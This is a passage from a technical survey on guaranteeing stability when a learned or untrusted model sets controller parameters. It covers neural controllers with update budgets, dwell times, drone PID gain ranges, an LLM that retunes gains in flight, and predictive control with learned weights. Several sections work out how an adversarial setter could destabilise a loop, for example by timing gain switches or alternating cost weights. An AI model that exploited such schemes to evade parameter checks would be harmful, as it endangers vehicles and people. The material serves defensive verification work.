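The disturbance must also have finite energy. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, note that this excludes Gaussian noise that never stops. The theorem also holds if the disturbance has a finite peak size instead of finite energy. This allows bounded noise that never stops, but the theorem then guarantees only that the state stays bounded.

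The most delicate assumption is that the model matches the plant. Suppose the true plant in the example keeps 0.6 of its state at each step, but the model still uses 0.5. The recovered disturbance is now w(t) + 0.1x(t−1), so the network's input depends on the state, which restores the feedback loop. The loop is stable only for m between −10 and 4. With m = 100, the state grows about 3.5-fold per step.

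Furieri and colleagues give a condition for this case. The gain γ of an operator is its worst-case amplification, the largest ratio of output size to input size. If F is the map from commands and disturbances to the state of the real plant, and Δ is the model error, the loop is stable whenever

γ(M) < 1 / (γ(Δ)·(γ(F) + 1)).

In the example, γ(F) = 2.5 and γ(Δ) = 0.1, so any M with a gain below about 2.86 is safe. The exact limit is 4, but the formula gives a lower limit because it also allows for errors in how the model treats the command. As the model error shrinks to zero, the limit rises to infinity, which recovers the original theorem. With an imperfect model, the setter is free only below a gain limit, and calculating that limit requires a bound on the model error.

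*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) shows that the guarantee holds for every stable M, at any gain, if the model's error dies out whatever the command, because such an error acts on the controller as one more finite disturbance. One example is the error from a wrong guess of the plant's starting state.

### Changing the weights

A guarantee that a controller is "stable for any weights" still assumes that the weights stay fixed, because its proof uses a single M for all time. An engineer who installs new weights during operation must either keep or reset the network's memory, and neither choice is automatically safe.

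If the network's memory carries over when its weights are replaced, its internal dynamics become a switched system. Alternating between two sets of weights could then be destructive, even if each set is harmless alone.

If the new network starts with an empty memory, it has no record of the disturbances that brought the plant to its present state. Saccani and colleagues therefore give it the current state as its first input, as though the plant had just started there. This lets the network respond to the present deviation, but it also makes the state an input to the controller again. In the example plant with an exact model and m = 1, a state of 1 goes to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 if the controller is left running. If a program reinstalls the controller with the same weights at every step, the command always equals the state, which then grows by half each time and exceeds 3,300 after 20 steps.

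### A budget for each update

Saccani and colleagues restore stability by limiting how much trouble each update can cause. They permit an update only if the size of the state is at most a threshold ε and

γ(F)·(γ(M) + 1)·ε ≤ r,

where M is the new network and r is the budget for that update. At the changeover, the state acts as a fresh disturbance of size at most ε. It enters the plant directly and also through the network, which can add γ(M) times as much, and the plant amplifies the total by up to γ(F). The left side therefore bounds the extra motion that the changeover can cause before the next update.

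The proof adds up these contributions over all updates. The squares of the budgets must have a finite sum if signals are measured by energy, and the budgets themselves must have a finite sum if signals are measured by the sum of their absolute values. The gains of all the networks must also share one upper bound.

The example plant with its exact model has γ(F) = 2. With r = 0.125 and a state of size 0.01, the new network may have a gain of up to 0.125/(2 × 0.01) − 1 = 5.25. For a state of size 0.05, the limit is 0.25. For a state of size 0.1, it would be negative, so the check rejects the update and the old controller stays. The old controller must keep its memory, because restarting it would count as an update.

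The budgets have to shrink, because with a fixed budget the state may never converge. Suppose the budget stays at 0.125 and the setter keeps reinstalling m = 1, which the check permits whenever the state is at most 0.03125. A small state grows by half at each step until it passes that threshold, halves when the check rejects m = 1, and then grows again. It continues to move between about 0.016 and 0.047 without converging.

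Shrinking budgets can also end adaptation. If the budget starts at 0.125 and falls by 10 per cent at each attempt, and noise holds the state at 0.01, no network passes after 18 reductions, whatever its gain. Saccani and colleagues offer a version for bounded, persistent disturbances in which part of the budget never shrinks. It guarantees that the state ends up within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance if every scheduled update meets the condition.

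This is a restricted-sequence guarantee, and the admissible set depends on the state. The check requires the current state, the current budget and a bound on the new network's gain, regardless of how the setter chose the weights.

### Two ways to schedule updates

In the time-scheduled version, the program attempts an update at regular intervals, which can be as short as one step. At each attempt, it measures the state and calculates the highest permitted gain. It then trains a network within that limit, or keeps the old network if no gain is low enough.

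In the state-triggered version, the designer fixes the gain limit in advance, and the program replaces the controller only once the state is small enough. With a limit of 5.25 and a budget of 0.125, the example plant would have to come within 0.01 of its target. This avoids wasted training, but the controller cannot change while the plant is far from its target, which may be when a change is most needed.

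Saccani and colleagues ease this problem by setting the budgets from a simulation. Early budgets are large because the simulated state is still large, and later ones shrink. The theorem still applies because a finite number of large budgets cannot make the sum infinite. However, large budgets weaken the bound on how far the state may stray in the meantime.

They tested the time-scheduled version in two simulations of robots, modelled as point masses with friction. In the first, two robots pass through a narrow valley to their targets, and the program attempts an update every two steps of 0.05 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average penalty, which combines distance from the target, control effort and closeness to obstacles, was 35.1 per cent lower than with the fixed network of Furieri and colleagues. When two sudden shocks hit the robots, it was 40.3 per cent lower. In the second, a robot follows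 a circle for 300 steps while avoiding two moving obstacles, and the program attempts an update at every step, with only 100 rounds of training each time. The penalty was lower and varied less than with the fixed network or with a planner that recomputed a sequence of commands at every step.

These results are good evidence that retraining improves performance. They provide little evidence about the stability guarantee, because any budgets have a finite sum over a run of 300 steps, and the paper does not report how often the check rejected an update. The tests also used only a setter that was meant to perform well.

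### Limiting how often the controller changes

An older remedy is to require the setter to wait a minimum time, called a dwell time, between switches. If every controller is stable when held fixed, a long enough dwell time lets the decay under each controller outweigh the destabilizing effect of switching.

The two harmful settings from the first section illustrate how to calculate a sufficient dwell time. With c = 2, each setting reduces its own Lyapunov function to at most two thirds of its previous value per step, and switching from one function to the other can triple the value. Three steps reduce the value to at most 8/27, and tripling that gives 8/9, which is below 1, so a dwell time of three steps is enough. Two steps are also enough for this pair, but the calculation with these Lyapunov functions doesn't show this.

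Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), relax the rule to an average. They allow at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows occasional bursts. For a closed and bounded set of stable linear systems, they prove that some finite τ guarantees stability whatever the value of N₀, although a larger N₀ permits more temporary growth. In the example, five extra switches could multiply the Lyapunov value by 3⁵ = 243 before the decay outweighs the growth.

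A parameter check can enforce an average dwell time with a counter that rises by one every τ seconds, up to a maximum of N₀, and falls by one at each switch. The check blocks switches while the counter is at zero. The value of τ has to come from a proof about average dwell time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a value that is safe as a minimum dwell time is not safe as an average.

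Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that during a forced wait between switches, the active controller's performance may become unacceptable. In a nonlinear plant, Hespanha and Morse add, the state may even escape to infinity in finite time. Their supervisor has no fixed wait. It compares how well several candidate models predict the plant and switches only when another model's error measure is better by a set proportion. This rule alone keeps switching slow on average. An untrusted setter isn't bound by such a rule, so the check must limit its switching.

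Requiring a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, suits a known list of controllers. Calculating it takes a decay rate for each controller and a limit on how much a switch can raise the Lyapunov value, and neither is known for a newly trained network. The method of Saccani and colleagues requires only the network's gain and sets no minimum time between switches.

### Building controllers for arbitrary switching

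Linear controllers can be designed so that no wait is needed between switches. Morse and Hespanha (2002) prove this in *Switching between stabilizing controllers* for a linear plant and a finite list of linear controllers that each stabilise it. The designer can always implement these controllers so that the loop stays stable whatever the order and timing of the switches.

The proof relies on the designer's freedom to choose a controller's internal variables, a freedom that also mattered in gain scheduling. Morse and Hespanha write every controller in Youla form, with a shared part and a stable part that differs between controllers. They then choose the internal variables of the differing parts so that one Lyapunov function works for all of them.

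In the harmful pair with c = 2, setting 1 turns (x1, x2) into (2x2, 0). If x1 and x2 are numbers in a controller's memory rather than physical quantities, the designer can store 4x2 in place of x2 and adjust the input and output to match. Setting 1 then turns the stored pair (y1, y2) into (0.5y2, 0). Similarly, storing 4x1 in place of x1 in setting 2 gives (0, 0.5y1). Each controller still responds exactly as before when held fixed, but the stored pair now shrinks to at most half its length at every step, whatever the order of the settings.

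The guarantee holds for any sequence of switches between controllers. Morse and Hespanha illustrate it with two controllers for an aircraft's roll angle, a slow one that copes well with sensor noise and a fast one that does not. They note that even a crude switching algorithm cannot destabilise the loop. An untrusted model could therefore switch between the two at any time without making the loop unstable.

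*A separation principle for linear switching systems* (Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine, 2008) extends the result to plants that themselves switch between configurations. The extension requires that some linear switching controller can stabilise the plant under arbitrary switching, and that the current configuration is available to the controller without delay. It allows a controller that does nothing while the configuration is constant and acts only around switches, so testing a single configuration would not reveal the controller's presence.

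Alternatively, Morse and Hespanha set the memory of the differing part to zero at each switch. This is also safe under any switching, but it can produce rough transitions. Pour Safaei, Hespanha and Stewart instead choose the starting memory by optimisation in *On Controller Initialization in Multivariable Switching Systems* (2012), which gave much smoother transitions in a simulated flexible beam. Optimising the memory can destabilise the loop if switches come too fast, so they either require an average dwell time or constrain how much each switch may raise a Lyapunov function. For their beam, the required average dwell time was as low as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which is no restriction in practice.

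Clearing the memory also works for neural networks if the model is exact. Each new network starts with an empty memory and receives only the disturbances from that moment on. If no network's gain exceeds some common limit, the command's size in each interval is at most that limit times the disturbance's size. The sum over all intervals is then finite, so the updates need no budget. However, the new network does not respond to any deviation that exists at the changeover, so the plant or the base controller has to correct it. Saccani and colleagues' method needs a budget because it lets the network respond to that deviation.

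### What has to be verified

The stability proof of Saccani and colleagues does not depend on the optimiser, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the weights. But the software that turns weights into a network must be trustworthy, because it enforces the gain limit. Recurrent equilibrium networks can be built so that every set of weights respects a prescribed limit. If the setter supplied another kind of network, someone would have to prove a bound on its gain. Running it on test signals shows only that the gain is at least the largest amplification observed.

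The check is invalid if the bound is false. In the worked example, a network with a claimed gain of 5.25 but a true gain of 50 could cause a disturbance of 2 × 51 × 0.01 = 1.02 at the changeover, which is eight times the budget.

The plant's gain must also be estimated carefully, because an underestimate lets unsafe updates through. An overestimate only makes the check stricter. For their robots, Saccani and colleagues calculate the bound from a matrix inequality at the lowest damping the friction can provide. The damping changes with speed, so the same Lyapunov function should also satisfy the inequality at the highest damping. Their proof also assumes an exact plant model, and they leave model error to future work.

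Even a fully verified gain bound does not keep the plant within its physical limits. With m = 100, the example plant reaches 100.5 and still satisfies the stability theorem. Giacomelli and colleagues train networks to respect limits on states and commands by repeatedly moving the simulated trajectories back inside them. In their simulations, this led to fewer violations than adding penalties to the training objective, though the controllers were more cautious. The loop remains stable if training stops early, but the limits hold on the sampled trajectories only if training converges, and Giacomelli and colleagues have not proved that it does.

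## Autopilot gains inside the documented ranges

The controllers in the previous sections came with theorems, but the controllers on most small drones do not. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, have hundreds of adjustable parameters, and their documentation lists a minimum and a maximum for most of them. These ranges act as an informal certificate that the drone should fly safely if every parameter is within its own range. Nobody has proved this, but several research groups have tested it.

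### What enforces a range

ArduPilot's programmers write each parameter's range in a comment beside it in the source code. ArduPilot's *Adding a New Parameter to Copter* explains that the ground station, the program on the operator's computer, uses these comments to advise users and limit what they can enter. The autopilot itself accepts most values unchecked. A contributor to the forum thread *Enforcing valid values of configuration parameters* says this is because checking every parameter would use too much of the drone's memory and some users need values outside the usual ranges. The ranges can also be wrong. Another thread, *SOAR_POLAR_K does not accept a value over 0.500*, concerns a parameter with a published range of 0 to 0.5 and a default of 25.6. The ground station has a "Force Save" option for such cases. A neural network that sends values straight to the autopilot bypasses the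 ground station.

PX4's *Parameter Reference* also lists a separate minimum and maximum for each parameter. In *UAVConfigFuzzer*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the PX4 user guide with the limits in the code. Only six of 19 parameters had the same minimum in both, and only six had the same maximum. The guide also left out ten of the code's 16 relations between pairs of parameters. One missing relation is that the cruising speed must stay below the maximum horizontal speed. A drone that violates it may fly backwards and loop erratically.

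Even the documented range of a single parameter can contain a bad value. The guide allows PX4's overall horizontal speed limit to be anything from −20 to 20. A negative value does not change the drone's other speed limits, but a value of zero sets the maximum speed to zero, and the drone gets stuck mid-mission. Zhou and colleagues confirmed their findings on a real drone, and PX4's maintainers acknowledged them.

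### Three gains and one inequality

Both autopilots use PID controllers, which add up three corrections. The proportional term multiplies the current error by a gain kp. The integral term multiplies the accumulated error by ki and removes lasting offsets, such as the drift from a steady wind. The derivative term multiplies the error's rate of change by kd and damps the motion.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, model the drone with the equation

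d²x/dt² + a2·dx/dt + a1·x = u,

where x is the quantity under control, u is the PID command, and a1 and a2 are constants of the machine that act like a spring's stiffness and friction. Putting the PID command into this equation and differentiating once to remove the integral gives the characteristic equation

s³ + (kd + a2)s² + (kp + a1)s + ki = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a nineteenth-century test, determines from the coefficients alone whether every motion dies out. For this equation, kd + a2, kp + a1 and ki must all be positive, and

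(kp + a1)(kd + a2) > ki.

If the two sides are equal, the equation factors into (s + kd + a2)(s² + kp + a1) = 0, and the second factor describes an oscillation that neither grows nor decays. The integral term causes this oscillation because the accumulated error takes time to unwind, so the controller keeps pushing after the drone has reached its target. Stiffness and damping have to counteract that push.

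Wang and colleagues give ArduPilot's ranges as 0.1 to 6 for kp, 0.02 to 1 for ki and 0 to 1 for kd. For a hypothetical machine with a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.5, the gains kp = 0.2, ki = 1 and kd = 0 are all in range, but the left side of the inequality is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is less than 1. The loop is unstable, and its oscillation doubles in amplitude about every six seconds. Raising kp to 2 makes the left side 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the loop is stable with the same ki and kd.

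It therefore makes no sense to ask whether ki = 1 is safe without knowing the other two gains. Separate limits can still exclude every unstable combination, but they have to allow for the worst case of the other gains. For the invented machine, each rule below is enough by itself to make the documented ranges safe for constant gains:

| Rule added to the documented ranges | Share of in-range combinations it rejects |
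|---|---|
| ki below 0.55 | 46% |
| kd above 0.41 | 41% |
| kp above 1 | 15% |
| (kp + 1)(kd + 0.5) above ki | 0.4% |

Only 0.4 per cent of the combinations are unstable, so 100 random tests would miss all of them about two times in three. The best set of separate limits, which only raises the minimum of kp to 1, rejects nearly 40 times as many combinations as necessary. The combined rule rejects only the unstable ones and takes one line of code.

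The combined rule requires knowledge of the machine. If a2 were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the repaired setting with kp = 2 would give 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and be unstable again. A parameter check should therefore use the lowest plausible values of a1 and a2, since raising either one makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

### Bad combinations in ArduPilot

Real autopilots have many more than three gains. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes an early search for bad combinations of 20 ArduPilot parameters, using a tool called LGDFuzzer that kept each parameter within its specified range. The team first recorded simulated flights of one standard mission under many configurations and trained a neural network to predict the drone's next state. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising candidates, then searched for configurations for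 which the network predicted large deviations. Because the network was much faster than the simulator, the team then simulated only the suspicious configurations.

LGDFuzzer examined 46,500 configurations and flagged 2,319, of which the simulator confirmed 2,036 as faulty. In 968 of these, the motors risked running out of thrust, and in 500 the drone left its planned path. The team tested 106 configurations on real drones, which strayed or crashed. The results show that keeping parameters in range isn't enough to prevent faults, but they don't measure how common bad combinations are, because the algorithm was designed to find them.

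Another 564 of the confirmed cases matter most for a learned parameter setter. ArduPilot checks some parameters before take-off and will not start if it finds a fault. It rejected these 564 configurations on the ground but accepted the same values in flight. In one demonstration, an upload during a mission made the drone crash. A model that adjusts gains in flight sends its values after this check, so the check offers no protection.

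An operator cannot rely on undoing a bad setting later. When one of the real drones flew off its path, the team switched it to landing mode by remote control, but the drone could not stabilise or land. Landing mode may depend on the same bad gains, so the parameter check has to run before each new value takes effect.

Han and colleagues also tried to repair the published ranges by narrowing them. They produced 143 alternative sets of limits, each a different compromise between safety and flexibility. One strict set contained 28 of the configurations they had tested, including one bad one, while a looser set contained 236, including 133 bad ones. They then repeated this with six parameters to compare ways of finding limits. An older method, which searches for each parameter's limits while keeping the others at their defaults, left 699 bad configurations among the 1,175 tested inside its limits.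 LGDFuzzer's narrowest limits left none, but only seven tested configurations fell inside them, which is little evidence that those limits are safe.

### Searching for the real boundary

Wang and colleagues built RouthSearch to find the boundary between good and bad gain combinations instead of tightening each range. The Routh–Hurwitz inequality indicates roughly where to look. For a fixed kp, the boundary should be a straight line in the plane of ki and kd. RouthSearch moves along kd in small steps and raises or lowers ki until the simulated flight changes from acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse. It then repeats the search for the next value of kp. A program judges each flight by checking its log against rules from the documentation, such as the rule that a drone returning home must climb if it is below a set altitude.

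The team tested four flight modes in ArduPilot and four in PX4, and used about 7,000 hours of processor time to label parameter combinations for comparison. On average, 92.0 per cent of the combinations that RouthSearch marked as bad really were bad. Wang and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but the share of bad combinations that RouthSearch missed matters more for a parameter check. That share averaged 15.3 per cent, and was 31.2 per cent in ArduPilot's zigzag mode. A check built from the zigzag boundary would approve almost a third of the bad combinations, any one of which would be enough for an adversarial setter.

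RouthSearch is more impressive as a tool for finding faults. In 48 hours it found an average of 3,853 bad combinations per flight mode, compared with 449 for *PGFuzz* (2021), which relies largely on random changes. Many of these combinations are close together and have the same cause, so there are fewer separate programming errors than bad combinations. The team identified three bugs in the autopilots, two of which PGFuzz did not find.

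The real boundary can be jagged rather than straight. One reason is that the inequality concerns only whether the error eventually disappears, not how quickly. A drone with small gains may satisfy it and still take too long to reach its target, which explains many of the misses in zigzag mode. Sensor noise and wind also shift the boundary, and each flight mode adds its own requirements. The judging program also makes mistakes. In the modes that fly circles, it sometimes failed a good combination because of a harmless deviation from a perfect circle.

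One of the bugs occurs with kp = 0.1, ki = 0.8 and kd = 0.4, all within ArduPilot's documented ranges. When the drone returns home with these gains, it circles the landing point but never gets close enough for the software to begin its descent. With the invented constants a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.5, these gains would satisfy the inequality, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 is above 0.8. Because the constants are invented, this isn't evidence against the inequality, but it does illustrate the risk of copying constants from another machine. In another bug, bad gains leave the drone circling in brake mode, which ignores the pilot's controls.

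### Repairs by a language model

Some researchers have used learned models to correct such settings in flight. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time rectifying flight control misconfiguration using intelligent agent*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that removed the instability in 85 per cent of cases, after four or five new configurations on average. Han, Li and Ma (2025) reported 80 per cent for another method.

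*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to choose new parameter values during flight. A program monitors the flight for four kinds of trouble: straying from the path, losing thrust, getting stuck and crashing. When it detects one, it sends the model the type of trouble, the current parameter values and the official ranges. The model returns new values, which the program uploads before it resumes monitoring. It allows up to five repairs per flight.

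With a DeepSeek model, the program repaired 97 per cent of 1,421 bad ArduPilot configurations, using an average of 1.17 attempts per success. With a Qwen model, it repaired 82 per cent and needed 2.91 attempts. These are good results for a model that receives only a short description of the problem. The gap also shows how much the outcome depends on the model that sets the parameters, and a guarantee should avoid that dependence.

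The official ranges appear only in the instructions to the language model. In the published algorithm, the program uploads the model's answer without checking it against those ranges, so a faulty or compromised model can set values outside them. A range check would be easy to add, but it would still accept bad combinations of values that are each within range.

"Repaired" means that the mission ended without a remaining alarm, which is much weaker than stability. The alarm for straying sounds only when the drone is more than 10 metres from its path for over ten consecutive readings. Suppose the invented machine had kp = 0.2, kd = 0 and ki = 0.62, slightly above the stability limit of 0.6. Its oscillation would double about every 100 seconds, so a 10-centimetre wobble would take about 11 minutes to reach 10 metres. A shorter mission would count as repaired. The repair also starts only after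 the drone is in trouble, which may be too late if it is close to the ground.

### Gains that keep changing

Nearly all of this evidence concerns constant settings. LGDFuzzer and RouthSearch evaluate a configuration by how the drone flies while the gains stay the same, and RisConFix changes them at most five times. A learned model might change the gains many times a second, and these tests provide little evidence about how the drone would fly then.

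The Routh–Hurwitz inequality has the same limitation. On the invented machine, let ki = 0.02 and kd = 0, and let the setter switch kp between 0.1 and 6. Both settings are in range and stable, since the left side of the inequality is 0.55 and 3.5 respectively. But if the setter chooses 0.1 whenever the machine moves away from its target and 6 whenever it moves back, the controller resists the outward swing weakly and then pulls the machine back hard. Each swing to one side and back takes about two seconds and ends with the machine moving roughly 1.5 times as fast as before. After 20 seconds, the oscillation is more than 50 times its original size. The spring with varying stiffness shows the same pumping effect, except that here the setter supplies the timing.

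Even a single change can pass through a bad combination if the autopilot receives the new gains one at a time. Suppose the gains are kp = 2, ki = 1 and kd = 0, which is stable, and the setter reduces kp to 0.2 and ki to 0.1, which is also stable. If the new kp arrives first, the drone flies with kp = 0.2 and ki = 1, the unstable combination from the first example, until the new ki arrives. A delay of a few milliseconds would do no harm, but if the message with the new ki is lost, the drone keeps the unstable gains. The check should therefore approve the new gains as a set, and the autopilot should apply them together.

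Testing has started to move beyond constant inputs. In *ConTest*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Lyapunov functions to guide a search for "spatial and temporal" faults in how ArduPilot and PX4 validate their inputs. They found 253, and the vendors acknowledged 54. Their guarantee covers how effectively the search finds bugs when the error in the drone's model is bounded, but it doesn't cover the flights themselves.

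## Predictive control with learned cost weights

A PID controller reacts to errors after they appear. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan ahead, so it can take account of limits such as the edge of a road or the grip of a tyre. At each time step, the controller does the following:

1. It measures the current state x.
2. It searches for the sequence of N inputs with the lowest predicted cost that keeps the predicted states and inputs within their limits. N is the horizon.
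3. It applies the first input, discards the rest and plans again from the next measured state.

The predicted cost is the sum of a stage cost ℓ(x, u) for each step and a terminal cost F for the final state. In a car, the stage cost might be q times the squared distance from the intended path plus r times the squared steering rate. The weights q and r set the balance between accuracy and smoothness. The best balance differs between straights and bends, so some engineers let a neural network change the weights as the car drives. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes learned models that also adjust the horizon, the terminal cost and the prediction model, and states that such tuning increases safety risks.

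### The standard stability proof

Planning ahead does not make the loop stable by itself, because a plan may look cheap only because its bad consequences come after the horizon. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set Ω around the target. The designer must also find a simple backup controller κ with two properties:

- From any state in Ω, κ respects all limits and keeps the next state in Ω.
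- Each step under κ lowers the terminal cost by at least that step's stage cost, so F(next state) + ℓ(x, κ(x)) ≤ F(x).

The proof uses κ, but the plant need never run under it. Suppose the current plan is u0, u1, …, u(N−1) and ends at a state xN in Ω. The controller applies u0. At the next step, the remaining inputs followed by κ(xN) form a complete new plan. If the model is exact, this plan stays within every limit and again ends in Ω. Therefore, if the search has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

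The leftover plan no longer includes the stage cost ℓ(x, u0), and the drop in F pays for the step added at the end. If V(x) is the lowest possible cost from state x, the leftover plan costs at most V(x) − ℓ(x, u0). The new search finds a plan at least as cheap, so

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u0),

where x⁺ is the next state. V is therefore a Lyapunov function. *On the Approximation of Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2018) gives a compact version of this proof.

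### What new weights break

The argument for recursive feasibility does not depend on the weights. If the limits, the model, the horizon and Ω stay the same, the leftover plan remains available whatever the new weights are. An untrusted setter can therefore change the weights at every step without the state ever breaking a hard limit. MPC thus has an any-sequence guarantee for staying inside a safe set. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2020) proves that, in plants that run in cycles, recursive feasibility likewise survives unpredictable changes in the cost.

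The stability argument does depend on the weights, because it compares V at two consecutive steps and needs V to be the same function both times. Consider a plant with two inputs:

x1⁺ = 2x2 + u1

x2⁺ = 2x1 + u2

Let the stage cost be x1² + x2² + r1·u1² + r2·u2², and let the terminal cost equal the exact cost of all later steps. Weight set A has r1 = 10 and r2 = 0.1, which penalizes the first input heavily and the second lightly. Set B swaps the two values. With A, the controller mostly leaves x1 alone and cancels x2, so the next state is about (1.76·x2, 0.03·x1). With B, it is about (0.03·x2, 1.76·x1). With either set held fixed, the state shrinks to about 6 per cent of its size every two steps.

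Alternating between A and B almost reproduces the harmful pair of settings from the first section. From (0, 1), the state moves to (1.76, 0) and then (0, 3.08), and after 20 steps it is about 77,000 times its original size. During the first step, the optimal cost under A falls from 5.9 to 4.3, as the proof requires, but the optimal cost of the new state under B's weights is 18.2. The second step, under B, lowers that to 13.2, and switching back to A raises it to 55.9.

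If hard limits stop either entry of the state from exceeding 10 in size, and both weight sets share a suitable terminal set, the state stays within the limits but the setter still prevents it from converging. The state grows until it reaches the limit and then alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10) forever.

New weights can also destabilise the loop, even if they then stay constant, when the terminal cost is not updated to match them. Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with the stage cost x² + r·u² and a horizon of one step. For r = 1, the matching terminal cost is about 4.24x², and the state shrinks to 38 per cent of its previous value at each step. If a network raises r to 10 and the terminal cost stays the same, the state grows by 40 per cent per step. One solution is to calculate the terminal cost for the heaviest weights the setter may choose. Lighter weights only reduce the stage cost, so the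 same κ and F still satisfy the inequality. This restores the fixed-parameter guarantee for every allowed weight, but the guarantee does not cover switching between weights.

### Horizons, terminal sets and models

Changing the horizon can remove every feasible plan. Suppose an object can move at most 1 metre per step and each plan must end exactly at the target. If the object starts 5 metres away, a horizon of five steps is long enough, but a horizon of three leaves no feasible plan. Shrinking the terminal set or tightening a limit can have the same effect.

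With an exact model, a longer horizon preserves feasibility because κ can supply the extra steps. But when there are disturbances, the controller must reserve a margin for them, and that margin depends on the horizon. *Varying Horizon Learning Economic MPC With Unknown Costs of Disturbed Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows that an equal or longer horizon keeps the next search feasible under its conditions, but notes that those conditions may fail later. A parameter check that tests only the next step could therefore approve a horizon that leads to an infeasible search later.

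Learned changes to the model of the plant or its disturbances also need a check, because a plan that ended in Ω under the old model may miss it under the new one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) covers a controller that learns parameters affecting the set of disturbances it must withstand. The paper suggests accepting an update only if the search stays feasible, shrinking the update until it does, or making feasibility a constraint on the learning itself. If the MPC is correctly formulated and the search is feasible after an update, it stays feasible until the next one. No feasibility problems arose in the paper's simulations, so they give little evidence of how often an update would fail the check.

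The control horizon, which is the number of planned inputs the controller applies before it plans again, is much easier to vary. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010) tests each admissible control horizon separately and concludes that the loop is stable for every sequence of them. The separate tests are enough because the control horizon does not appear in the predicted cost, so V is a common Lyapunov function for all its values.

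### When a limit has a price

A gust of wind or an error in the model can push the plant into a state from which no plan respects all the limits, and the MPC search then returns nothing. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, note that most implementations avoid this by relaxing limits on the state. The plan may exceed a limit by some amount s, called a slack variable, but the program penalizes the excess.

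Suppose the intended path runs 3 metres to the right of a lane's centre, but the road ends at 1 metre. The controller chooses the position z that minimises (z − 3)² + λs, where s is the distance beyond the road's edge. At the edge, moving further out reduces the tracking term (z − 3)² at a rate of 4 per metre. If λ is at least 4, the penalty λs outweighs this reduction, and the car stays at 1 metre. If λ is below 4, the controller leaves the road to follow the path more closely, choosing 1.5 metres when λ = 3 and 2.5 metres when λ = 1.

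A penalty is exact if it leads to a violation only when no plan can avoid one. In general, the threshold for exactness is the rate at which the optimal cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. This rate depends on the state, so the penalty must exceed its largest value over all the states the plant may reach. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is a standard reference on the method. A penalty on s² alone is not exact at any finite size. In the example, a penalty of 100s² still leaves the car 2 centimetres off the road.

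The threshold also depends on the other weights. If a network multiplies the tracking weight by 10, the threshold rises from 4 to 40. A penalty of 5, which used to keep the car on the road, now lets it drive 1.75 metres past the edge. The guarantee that hard limits hold for any sequence of weights therefore does not carry over to softened limits, even if the network cannot change the penalty. A check that calculates λ for the heaviest tracking weights and the worst state can restore the exact penalty. This calculation is often missing in practice, and *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* says that how far to soften a constraint is usually decided by trial and error.

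### A catalogue of tested weights

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) try to make the network safe by limiting its choices. Their MPC steers and accelerates a simulated Volkswagen T7 along a racing line. An automatic search first tests 450 combinations of seven parameters, holding each combination fixed during its test, to find those that keep both the speed error and the maximum distance from the line small. It rejects any combination that breaks the MPC's constraints or lets the car stray too far from the line.

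The team compiles a catalogue of 26 sets of cost weights from the best results. Eleven suit straights, eleven suit bends, and four are compromises. A neural network takes the car's recent motion and the road ahead as input and selects a set every 1.6 seconds. The team trains it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different sets and is rewarded for accurate driving.

The trained network achieved a better combination of path and speed accuracy than any single set in the catalogue, including on a track not used in the search or the training. An untrained network drove about as well as a fixed compromise set or weights chosen by a human expert. Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that the method guarantees safe and optimal performance even with an untrained agent.

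The evidence doesn't support a guarantee. Every set of weights passed its tests while the weights stayed fixed, so those tests didn't directly measure the effect of switching. An evaluation lasts 110 seconds and contains 69 choices, which allows more than 10⁹⁷ sequences. The untrained network is also a weak test of switching, because its random starting values confined it to part of the catalogue and it wasn't optimized to find a harmful order. A harder test would train the same network to drive the car as far from the line as possible.

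The catalogue also includes two softening penalties, one on the violation and one on its square. Changing sets can therefore change how readily the car exceeds a limit, such as the one on combined braking and cornering. A set's penalty may have been above the threshold in every state the car reached when tested with that set. If the controller switches to it after another set has brought the car into a bend faster or further off line, the threshold may be higher than in any of those tests. Taking the penalties out of the catalogue and fixing them above the threshold for all 26 sets would remove this risk.

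The 1.6-second wait, or 80 simulation steps, acts as a dwell time and makes the design safer than one that switches freely. In the two-input example, holding each set for two steps is enough, because two steps reduce the optimal cost to 0.3 per cent of its earlier value and a switch multiplies it by at most 4.2. The car's wait may well be long enough too, but nobody has shown this, and Zarrouki and colleagues report neither a decay rate for each set nor a bound on the jump in cost at a switch.

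### New weights fifty times a second

Later work gives the network more freedom. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) let the network choose seven weights from continuous ranges every 0.02 seconds, 80 times as often as in the catalogue design. The ranges come from tuning with fixed weights. The network cannot change the prediction model, the constraints or any softening penalty, which removes one weakness of the catalogue.

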